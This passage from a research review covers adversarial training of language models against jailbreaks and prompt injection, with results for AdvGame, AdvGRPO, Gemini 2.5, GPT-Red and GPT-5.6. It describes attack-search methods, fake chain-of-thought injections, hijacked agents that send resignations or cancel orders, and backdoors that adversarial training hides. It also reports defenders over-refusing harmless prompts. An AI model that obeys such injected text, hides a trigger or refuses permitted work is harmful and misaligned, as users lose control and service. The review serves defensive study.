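|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and imitation | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and imitation | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

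Self-play produced the safer defender on most measures, but imitation reduced this advantage and removed it entirely on DAN. The comparison without imitation also favors self-play because self-play used about 50% more training samples and took 44% to 48% longer.

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and it used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. They conclude that a changing defender keeps the attacker's tactics varied. However, Tava's co-trained attacker ended up almost as narrow as the one trained against a frozen defender. The studies differ in their models, rewards and measures of variety, so a changing defender may help in some setups but does not guarantee variety.

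### Two models and a moving average

AdvGame updates its attacker and defender at the same time with online DPO. At each step, the attacker writes two versions of a request, and the defender writes two responses to each valid version for the judge to compare. The prompts and responses come from moving-average copies of the two models. After each update, the method blends the newest parameters into these copies, so the training data change more gradually than the models.

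Paulus and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each one mattered. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
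| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Data from an attacker that was not trained to break the defender still made the defender much safer. Training the attacker helped further, especially on WildJailbreak, but removing the moving average hurt results far more than leaving the attacker untrained. Paulus and colleagues suggest that, without averaging, the models overfit to recent changes.

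In the two-attack example, averaging the parameters of the defenders with s = 0 and s = 1 gives exactly the best compromise. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, because averaging two models' parameters does not generally average their behavior. A moving average also differs from fictitious play because it gives more weight to recent models.

AdvGame worked less evenly on Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but on DAN it fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. The defender also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. Its compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

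### Training the attacker first

Bullwinkel and colleagues call their method AdvGRPO because it trains both the attacker and the defender with GRPO. They first train the attacker alone against GPT-4.1. They then train it together with a fresh defender, switching every ten steps between updating the attacker and updating the defender. Half of the requests in each defender batch are harmless.

The table compares AdvGRPO with the two earlier methods on Qwen2.5-7B. Its first four percentage columns give attack success, and the last two give compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. WildGuardTest is another collection of harmful requests.

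| Defender training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak compliance | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
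| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues took the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame figures from Paulus and colleagues, whose evaluation gave different results for the original model. Paulus and colleagues measured attack success against it on HarmBench at 31.6%, compared with 18.8% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' evaluation, and its compliance with harmless requests on XSTest at 82.4%, compared with 95.6%. AdvGame lowered XSTest compliance by only 1.2 percentage points within its own evaluation, but the drop looks much larger in the table because the results come from different evaluations. The fairest comparison is between each defender and the original model in the same evaluation. Measured this way, AdvGame cut attack success by 85% on HarmBench and 72% on DAN, while AdvGRPO with the larger attacker cut it by 75% and 39%.

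Self-RedTeam's results depend even more on the evaluation. Liu and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2%, whereas Paulus and colleagues found that the rate stayed at 36.3%. The methods also use different training data. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame train on simple requests from WildJailbreak, which may improve their results on that benchmark's disguised requests, while AdvGRPO takes its harmful requests from another dataset.

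AdvGRPO's two attackers are easier to compare because the evaluation is the same. Before co-training, the 14-billion-parameter attacker was stronger, succeeding on 79.5% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1, compared with 69.5% for the 7-billion-parameter attacker. Attacks also succeeded less often against the defender co-trained with the larger attacker on all four benchmarks. However, that defender complied with fewer harmless requests, and each setting had only one co-training run. The difference between the defenders on DAN, 1.7 percentage points, is small compared with the standard deviation of 5.8 across three runs in a separate experiment.

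That experiment also tested whether the attacker needs training before the defender joins. With a fixed budget of 300 steps, the results over three runs were as follows.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGRPO | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| No attacker pre-training | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |
| Switching after every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |

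Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that an untrained defender can learn to deflect weak attacks more easily than an untrained attacker can discover strong ones. The defender then wins almost every time, which leaves GRPO few reward differences to learn from. Pre-training the attacker lowered average attack success on every benchmark, although the results overlap between runs. Switching after every step showed no sign of advantage over switching every ten.

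### What a falling success rate shows

During co-training, researchers usually plot how often the current attacker beats the current defender. A falling curve may mean that the defender has improved, that the attacker has become weaker, or both. The curve can fall even while the attacker improves, if the defender improves more.

Cross-checkpoint testing distinguishes between these possibilities. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one point in training. Let S(i, j) be the success rate of the attacker saved at time i against the defender saved at time j. The training curve shows only S(0, 0), S(1, 1) and so on. The following two invented runs have the same training curve, which falls from 60% to 20%.

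| Run and attacker | Against old defender | Against new defender |
|---|---|---|
| First run, old attacker | 60% | 5% |
| First run, new attacker | 80% | 20% |
| Second run, old attacker | 60% | 55% |
| Second run, new attacker | 25% | 20% |

In the first run, the attacker improved against both defenders, but the defender improved more. In the second, the defender barely changed and the attacker became much weaker. The total change divides into two parts:

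S(1, 1) − S(0, 0) = [S(0, 1) − S(0, 0)] + [S(1, 1) − S(0, 1)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the defender, measured against the old attacker, and equals −55 percentage points in the first run and −5 in the second. The second bracket is the effect of changing the attacker, measured against the new defender, and equals +15 points in the first run and −35 in the second. Using the new attacker and old defender as the fixed opponents would give somewhat different values, so researchers should publish all four success rates.

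An attacker may have a low success rate against the old defender because it has specialized in beating the new one, so a low rate alone does not show that the attacker is weak. The second run gives clearer evidence of weakness because the new attacker beats the new defender, which it is training against, far less often than the old attacker does.

The published experiments cover only parts of such a table. Paulus and colleagues gave their final AdvGame attacker ten tries at each HarmBench request. It succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen model, 40.9% against the Self-RedTeam defender and 11.3% against its own defender. The attacker was the same each time, so the drop from 55.6% to 11.3% comes from the defender. This comparison doesn't include earlier attackers, so it can't show whether the attacker weakened during training. In Tava's tests, later attackers beat the untrained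 defender far more often than early ones did, so they had become stronger even as they lost variety.

Researchers can also isolate the defender's improvement by running the same outside attack before and after training. Qwen2.5-14B improved with Self-RedTeam, though unevenly. The success rate of PAIR fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, while that of X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%.

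Paulus and colleagues warn that when the attacker and defender share parameters, safety training could also weaken the attacker by making the shared model refuse to write harmful attacks. Attack success would then fall even if the defender were no better at resisting attacks. To check for this, researchers can pair an attacker from one checkpoint of the model with a defender from another.

Testing more checkpoints can also reveal forgetting. Suppose the first attacker succeeds 60% of the time against the original defender, 5% after one round of training and 45% after two. The second round has undone most of the first round's improvement against that attacker, even if the latest attacker rarely succeeds. Developers may then be better off keeping the defender whose strongest saved attacker has the lowest success rate, rather than the latest defender. They can also add the first attacker's prompts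 back to the training data.

For this test, the saved attackers should write new prompts for goals outside the training set, since the defender may have memorized its responses to the old prompts. With ten attackers, 200 goals and ten attempts per goal, the attackers write 20,000 prompts. Testing each prompt against ten defenders takes 200,000 responses. Attackers that adapt to the defender's replies need more compute, because they must write new prompts for each defender.

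## Use in production models: Gemini, ChatGPT Atlas and GPT-5.6

Google and OpenAI have trained widely used models on machine-written attacks, mostly to resist indirect prompt injection. Nearly all the published evidence comes from the companies themselves. Its strength depends on whether they tested the newly trained model against stored attacks or against an attacker that could adapt to it, and on whether the same attacker had supplied the training data.

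### Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5. In the main tests, a conversation already contains something private, such as a passport number, when the user asks Gemini to summarize an email or calendar event in which an attacker has planted text. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that passes the private information to the attacker.

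The attacker has to write this text without seeing the conversation, so it looks for one that works in as many conversations as possible:

max over x of E_c[probability that x succeeds in conversation c].

Shi and colleagues report the success rate of the best text each search method found, measured on conversations the search had not used. A rate of 90% means that a single text worked in 90% of the test conversations. If L(x) averages over conversations as well as responses, a 90% rate implies a worst-case risk of about 0.9 or higher.

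The attacks on Gemini came from three search methods. In TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attacks. In Actor-Critic, one model writes attacks and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the harmful function call. Beam search adds random tokens to an attack and keeps those that raise this probability. In every scenario, at least one method found an attack that worked in over 70% of conversations against Gemini 2.0 without defenses. Finding a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

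Shi and colleagues built the training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations that involved many tools and several kinds of private information.
2. They ran the three search methods and gave the resulting attacks to a language model as examples. It wrote many thousands more, and they kept those that succeeded.
3. They added a warning to the prompt to get a safe response to each attack. They kept the response only if Gemini had ignored the attack and done what the user asked.

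They used these examples for supervised fine-tuning and also trained Gemini with reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool. The table shows the success rate of the best attack from each method when it could adapt to the model under test.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
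|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of these success rates fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the best method, and the highest success rate for the calendar tool fell only from 100% to 94.6%. The two models also differ in more than their safety training. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably limited the improvement against natural-language attacks, because models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack.

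Gemini 2.5 appeared much more robust when tested on old attacks. Shi and colleagues collected 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had run only this test.

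An adaptive search can also fail to find an attack that works. Shi and colleagues tested other defenses on Gemini 2.0, and in 8 of 24 comparisons, attacks developed against the defended model did worse than attacks carried over from the undefended one. They suspect that a defense can deprive the search of useful feedback while leaving the model vulnerable. This may partly explain beam search's 0% success rate against Gemini 2.5.

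The tests also used the same three search methods that supplied the training attacks, so they show how Gemini 2.5 handles new texts and a new tool, but not a new kind of attacker. Shi and colleagues say that any protection against unknown attacks is impossible to quantify.

Adding the warning to the prompt at test time made a larger difference than the training. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar tool was 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. Because the warning is an instruction not to reveal private information, it could also block requests from users who want to share some. Shi and colleagues suspect the warning works unusually well in their simple tests, where an attack needs only one extra function call. They recommend combining training with defenses outside the model.

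Shi and colleagues report that training on attacks did not noticeably reduce Gemini's general usefulness. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, in line with other leading models. That score doesn't directly measure whether the model began treating harmless emails and files as suspicious.

### ChatGPT Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent can click, type and read pages on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to hijack this agent.

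While reasoning, the attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and tries again, often several times, before submitting a final attack. OpenAI does not show users the agent's reasoning, so its own attacker has information that outsiders lack.

This feedback is useful because an attack on a browser agent may take tens or hundreds of steps to succeed, and a final verdict of success or failure gives little information about which step went wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email makes the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

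OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed, so the training data change as the agent's weaknesses do. OpenAI also imitates techniques it sees real attackers use, which can expose weaknesses its own attacker has missed.

By December 2025, OpenAI had released a version of the agent trained this way to all Atlas users. It published no attack success rates from before or after the training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The company says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

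### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI published much more about GPT-Red in July 2026. Developers had already rewarded models for resisting attacks, and Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The attacks usually came from people, prompted language models or real incidents. Wallace and colleagues argue that these sets of attacks are too small, so a model can learn their patterns and remain vulnerable to attackers that adapt.

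They started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained it together with a group of defenders. Each iteration has seven steps:

1. The training program chooses a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The program discards the test runs.
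4. The program checks that the attack and the task are valid.
5. It inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. It calculates separate rewards for GPT-Red and the defender.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Because the program discards the test runs, the defender trains only on the attack that GPT-Red selects. This resembles selecting the worst of N samples, except that GPT-Red can learn from each draft before writing the next. Wallace and colleagues compared the two approaches using a prompted model as the attacker. With the same number of calls to the defender, revising drafts broke more tasks than independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of calls.

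The rewards are usually asymmetric. In indirect prompt injection, GPT-Red only has to achieve its malicious goal, while the defender has to resist the attack and complete the user's task. If the defender ignores the attack but abandons the task, neither succeeds, so the game is not zero-sum. In direct injection, where a program can often check whether the defender broke an instruction, the rewards are often symmetric.

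For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the defender's response is to a maximally harmful answer. GPT-Red is trained to raise this score and the defender is trained to lower it. Unlike L(x), the score distinguishes a slightly harmful answer from a very dangerous one.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as OpenAI had spent on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 production models. They call this the largest documented safety training run. They also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would remain good at following instructions and using tools.

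### Many defenders instead of one

In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders, especially defenders that resisted different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses.

Testing drafts helps an attacker when defenders have different weaknesses. As an invented example, suppose one general attack succeeds 60% of the time against each of three defenders. Each defender also has its own weakness, and an attack on that weakness succeeds 90% of the time against that defender and 10% against the other two. An attacker that can't tell which defender it faces should use the general attack, because a specialized one would succeed only about 37% of the time on average. If it can test drafts first, it can identify the defender's weakness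 and succeed 90% of the time.

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders with fixed parameters, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent. But an attacker that adapts in this way could still repeat the same attack against any one defender. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks also varied within the same task, but they base this on reading the attacks rather than on a published measure.

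Other experiments suggest that updating the defenders also helped. When only the attacker learned, it did better against the defender it had trained on but worse against others, and it was more likely to collapse. In a smaller run that updated both models, later attacker checkpoints did better against nearly all defender checkpoints. The defender also became more robust than defenders trained against a prompted attacker with fixed parameters, and it improved faster.

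Wallace and colleagues compared the finished GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public competition. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human red-teamers broke it in 13%. Part of this advantage comes from testing draft attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote one attack without access to the defender, and did much better with access. People may also find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

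GPT-Red's attacks also worked when moved from a simulation to a real system. After practicing on a simulated copy of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red made the real agent cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that outsiders can't use its capabilities.

### Training and testing GPT-5.6

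GPT-Red had finished training when it generated attacks for GPT-5.6, so it did not keep learning as GPT-5.6 improved. The repeated rounds of attack and training happen across model releases instead. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, though the company publicly gives GPT-5.3 as the starting point. Comparisons between successive GPT models therefore don't isolate the effect of this training.

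For one set of attacks, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender over several trials. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. This made the test harder but left some of the best data out of training. A developer trying to minimize tail harm would instead train on the strongest attacks. They also excluded one dataset from each type of task, and all agentic coding tasks, from the attack training.

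The table separates the main prompt-injection tests by who wrote the attacks and whether the attacker could adapt to GPT-5.6.

| Test | Attacker | Attacks | Share resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacks, held-out datasets and coding | GPT-Red | Replayed | Above 50% on every set, up to 89% |
| Fake chain-of-thought | A specialized attacker from the same project | Replayed | 95.9% |
| Public competition, original attacks | People | Replayed | 100% |
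| Public competition, same scenarios | GPT-Red | New and adaptive | Above 96% |
| Direct injection | GPT-Red | New and adaptive | About 99.95% |

The range from 50% to 89% covers results on different held-out sets at the end of training, not improvement during training. On the hardest set, GPT-5.6 may still have failed on almost half of the attacks. Some of these failures could be grading errors or unclear cases, which Wallace and colleagues say can prevent any model from reaching 100%.

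Fake chain-of-thought attacks imitate the defending model's reasoning so that it mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own plan. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of them. It had received substantial robustness training, but not against automated attackers as strong as GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this class of attack before OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, so the improvement shows that OpenAI largely fixed a known weakness, but it is weaker evidence of robustness to classes that GPT-Red never found.

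The perfect score on human-written attacks excludes one success that the grader recorded by mistake. These attacks came from an earlier competition, and nobody revised them to beat GPT-5.6. The Gemini results show that such revision can make a large difference.

In the adaptive competition test, GPT-Red could revise its attacks, and the scenarios were new to GPT-5.6. But GPT-Red had also written GPT-5.6's training data, so the test misses the same kinds of attack as the training. The paper includes no test in which an outside attacker adapts to GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) says independent tests are still needed.

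TechRepublic reports that the adaptive attack's success rates against the three GPT-5.6 models were 3.77% for Sol, the flagship, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the cheapest. These are averages per attempt, so they don't show how many scenarios an attacker could break by trying repeatedly. If every attempt were independent and had a 3.77% chance of success in every scenario, 15 attempts per scenario would break 44% of the scenarios. If the attack always worked in a few scenarios and never worked in the rest, 15 attempts would still break only 3.77%.

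OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also gives results for known injection attacks against search and function-calling tools. The share of attacks resisted rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 56.8% for GPT-5.2, 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Terra again did slightly better than Sol, at 94.6%.

Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, image attacks and jailbreaks. GPT-5.6's results fit this pattern. OpenAI found that Sol resisted adaptive multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, despite Sol's large gains on prompt injection. OpenAI was still revising this evaluation and described the results as provisional.

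Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests by default, but their public account gives no figures for over-refusal.

### Later results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cut the failure rate to about one-eighteenth. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

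The gains were smaller on attacks from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' security, selected 1,810 indirect injections from its public competitions. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a scenario at 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about one-third as high. This reduction is not directly comparable with the GPT-Red figures, which count single attempts. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so training may not explain the whole improvement. The attacks came from a fixed collection and did not adapt to Astra.

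OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also used its newest internal attackers to test Astra for jailbreaks. Some tests separated the attacker from the training data more clearly than the GPT-Red tests did. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set, half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra refused a high share of the whole set. In a multi-turn test, the attackers could adapt to Astra's answers and differed considerably from those used in training. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt, and it did better than earlier models. OpenAI designed both the attackers and the grading, but this test comes closer to measuring worst-case risk than an average over single attempts does.

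## What defenders learn from machine-written attacks

If attacks succeed less often after training, the defender may have learned to recognize harmful requests, or it may only have learned to recognize how this attacker writes. In the second case, it relies on artifacts, which are features that predict "attack" in the training data but do not make a request harmful, such as a stock opening, unusual length or a role-play framing.

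In the earlier arithmetic, training on a family of prompts fixed the whole family. Suppose instead that 85% of the attacker's E prompts share one opening, and the defender learns to refuse anything with that opening. The defender's average L(x) on the attacker's E prompts falls from 0.95 to about 0.14. The maximum is still 0.95, because a person can write an E prompt with a different opening.

During training, this defender would look successful. If half the training prompts are attacks, and the opening appears in 85% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless prompts, a rule based only on the opening is right 92% of the time. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn such simple cues first and then gain little reward from learning anything else. They tracked a model during safety training with reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, its refusals came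 to depend on the chat template, the standard markers that software places around a user's message. That dependence then shrank, but over-refusal kept rising until about step 100, which suggests that the model had begun to react to sensitive words. By then the reward was close to its maximum, so the training signal was too weak to teach the model much about intent.

### A defender that fit its training data

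In Tava's second study, a defender trained against a very repetitive attacker. Late in the co-trained run, most attacks began with the same four words. Each update trained the defender with DPO on at most 64 pairs of responses to successful attacks and 32 pairs for harmless prompts.

The defender fit these pairs almost perfectly. Its training loss fell from 0.62 to between 0.02 and 0.06. From the eighth of its 12 updates onward, it favored the preferred response more strongly than the original model did on each of the last 20 pairs in every update. Yet over the last four iterations, 57% to 65% of new attacks succeeded, compared with 51% to 67% against a defender that had received no training.

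Attacks with the common opening succeeded more often than the others, so this defender does not seem to have learned even that artifact. One possible reason is that DPO compares two fixed texts, so a defender can do well by making one particular harmful answer very unlikely while still writing other harmful answers.

The updates were also small, at about 12 optimizer steps each, and Tava cautions that more extensive training could give a different result. The attacker could adapt over two updates before the defender trained again. The study is therefore a reason not to treat a good fit to attack data as evidence of resistance, but it doesn't show what a well-trained defender would have learned. In the check for over-refusal, the defender refused at most one more of 56 harmless prompts than the original model did, but those prompts were ordinary instructions without the attacker's opening.

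### Earlier results with human adversaries

Researchers met a related problem when they paid people to write examples that would fool a language model, hoping that models trained on these examples would rely less on superficial patterns. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on varied tests from other sources. Because the assignment was random, differences between the two groups of workers probably don't explain the results.

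A short period of data collection might not be enough, so *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) studies the effect of continuing for many rounds. Its experiment runs for 20 rounds on a restricted set of texts and tests models on new examples about the same texts. This can show whether adversarial data eventually covers the difficult cases for those texts, but robustness on other texts would need a separate test.

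Training the attacker creates another problem, because its attacks are often far more repetitive than those written by a group of people. Bullwinkel and colleagues found weaker results on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which fits the same pattern of models improving mostly against attacks similar to those they trained on.

### Refusing harmless text that resembles an attack

A defender that relies on artifacts will probably refuse harmless prompts that contain them. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that fine-tune models to resist prompt injection. Attacks in these methods' training data often come late in the prompt, so the researchers put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt, with no attack. The table gives their results for MMLU questions.

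| Model and defense | Refuses first question | Refuses second question | Accuracy on second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, none | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, none | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

A test with one question per prompt would have missed most of this damage. The researchers also inserted single words common in attacks, such as "override", into harmless prompts. This raised false refusals by up to 50%, but random technical terms of similar length did not.

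A model can learn the same kind of shortcut from ordinary harmful requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed only the harmful part of harmful requests from a training set. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, also contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". An uncensored version of Llama-3 refused 3.6% of the cleaned requests before safety training and 100% after training on harmful requests alone. When the researchers added ordinary harmless instructions to the training data and gave them 80% of the weight in the loss, the model still refused 71%. Refusals became less common as the researchers reworded the cleaned requests to be less like the originals, falling to 45% for the least similar versions.

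Training on machine-written injections can make agents finish fewer ordinary tasks. He and colleagues measured how many of 97 such tasks, with no attack present, each model completed before and after the training.

| Model and source of attacks | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 61.9% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 61.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
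| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 40.2% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 40.2% | 25.8% | 16.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning may teach a model to abandon a task whenever a tool returns text phrased as a command. The models could also have failed tasks because fine-tuning damaged their general ability to use tools. Completion rates alone don't distinguish these explanations, so researchers would have to check how many of the failed tasks ended in a refusal.

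### When training sharpens a hidden trigger

Adversarial training can also teach a model to distinguish the attacks that developers found from the one they missed. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied this danger in *Sleeper Agents* by training models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so they hid the harmful behavior more effectively instead of losing it.

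Suppose a model always misbehaves when it sees an exact trigger phrase, and misbehaves 20% of the time on similar phrases. The attacker finds only the similar ones. If the developers train the model to respond safely to those, it can learn to misbehave on the exact trigger alone. The attack success rate then falls from 20% to zero, but L(x) for the trigger stays at 1, so the worst-case risk is unchanged. The trigger is also harder to find, because similar phrases no longer cause misbehavior that would hint at it.

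Hubinger and colleagues showed that a defender can respond to attack data by narrowing a bad behavior until the attacker no longer finds it. They had planted the behavior on purpose, using backdoors, so the result doesn't establish how often ordinary models contain anything similar.

Sheshadri and colleagues later tried to remove backdoors without knowing the triggers, using latent adversarial training. They tested it on five models in which other researchers had planted keyword triggers. The method was very successful on all five and caused no substantial loss of performance on prompts without a trigger. But Sheshadri and colleagues had a rough idea of the harmful behavior and used a separate set of harmful text to represent it. The five models also did not include those of Hubinger and colleagues, whose backdoors may be harder to remove.

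### Tests that separate the explanations

Four tests give different results depending on whether the defender responds to harm or to style.

| Test prompts | Defender that recognizes harm | Defender that recognizes the attacker's style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests in the attacker's style | Answers them | Refuses them |
| Harmful requests in plain style | Refuses them | Gains nothing from the training |
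| Attacks written by people | Resists them | Resists only those that share the style |
| Attacks from an unrelated attacker | Resists them | Resists only those that share the style |

A real defender can respond to both harmful content and the attacker's style. Suppose it refuses 1% of plain, harmless requests, so the odds of refusal are 1 to 99, and that harmful content and the attacker's style each multiply those odds by 99. It then refuses 99% of the attacker's prompts, but it also refuses 50% of harmless requests in the same style and complies with 50% of harmful requests in a plain style. The attack success rate of 1% does not reveal either problem.

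In the style-swap test, developers keep an attack's wording and structure but replace its goal with a harmless one. They need to run the test both before and after training, since many models already refuse some of these prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. With four responses sampled per prompt, about 9% of the prompts drew four refusals. If every prompt had the same 17.5% chance of refusal, only about 0.1% would have drawn four. Roughly half of all refusals therefore came from prompts that the model refused every time, and the average refusal rate doesn't show how useless the model is on those prompts.

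Plain harmful requests provide evidence in both directions. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, found that training only on disguised prompts greatly improved resistance to disguised attacks but not to plain harmful requests. That is what we would expect if the model had partly learned the disguise. In contrast, *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defense that adjusts a small number of a model's attention heads, can work without any disguised attacks in its training data:

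| Harmful training data | Attacks rejected | Harmless but suspicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG attacks only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

The defender trained on plain requests never saw an attacker's style, so it can't have learned one. Much of the available protection may therefore come from strengthening the distinction the model already makes between harmful and harmless requests. However, the rejection rates are averages over several attacks, so one attack could often work even when the average is high.

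In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker without showing it any known jailbreaks, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist its successful prompts. They tested the defender on five unrelated attack methods, including PAIR, TAP and translation into languages with little training data. The average harm score, which measures whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its response was, fell by 43.2%. An otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed kind of attack did not generalize this way.

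They conclude that the defender learned the underlying ways of framing a harmful request, not just the surface patterns of one method, but the detailed results are more mixed. The reduction was only 20% to 28% for PAIR, and translation attacks became slightly more effective on one of the two benchmarks. Hand-written jailbreaks still succeeded 27.8% of the time, although the defender resisted every plain harmful request and every stored PAIR or GCG attack in the same evaluation.

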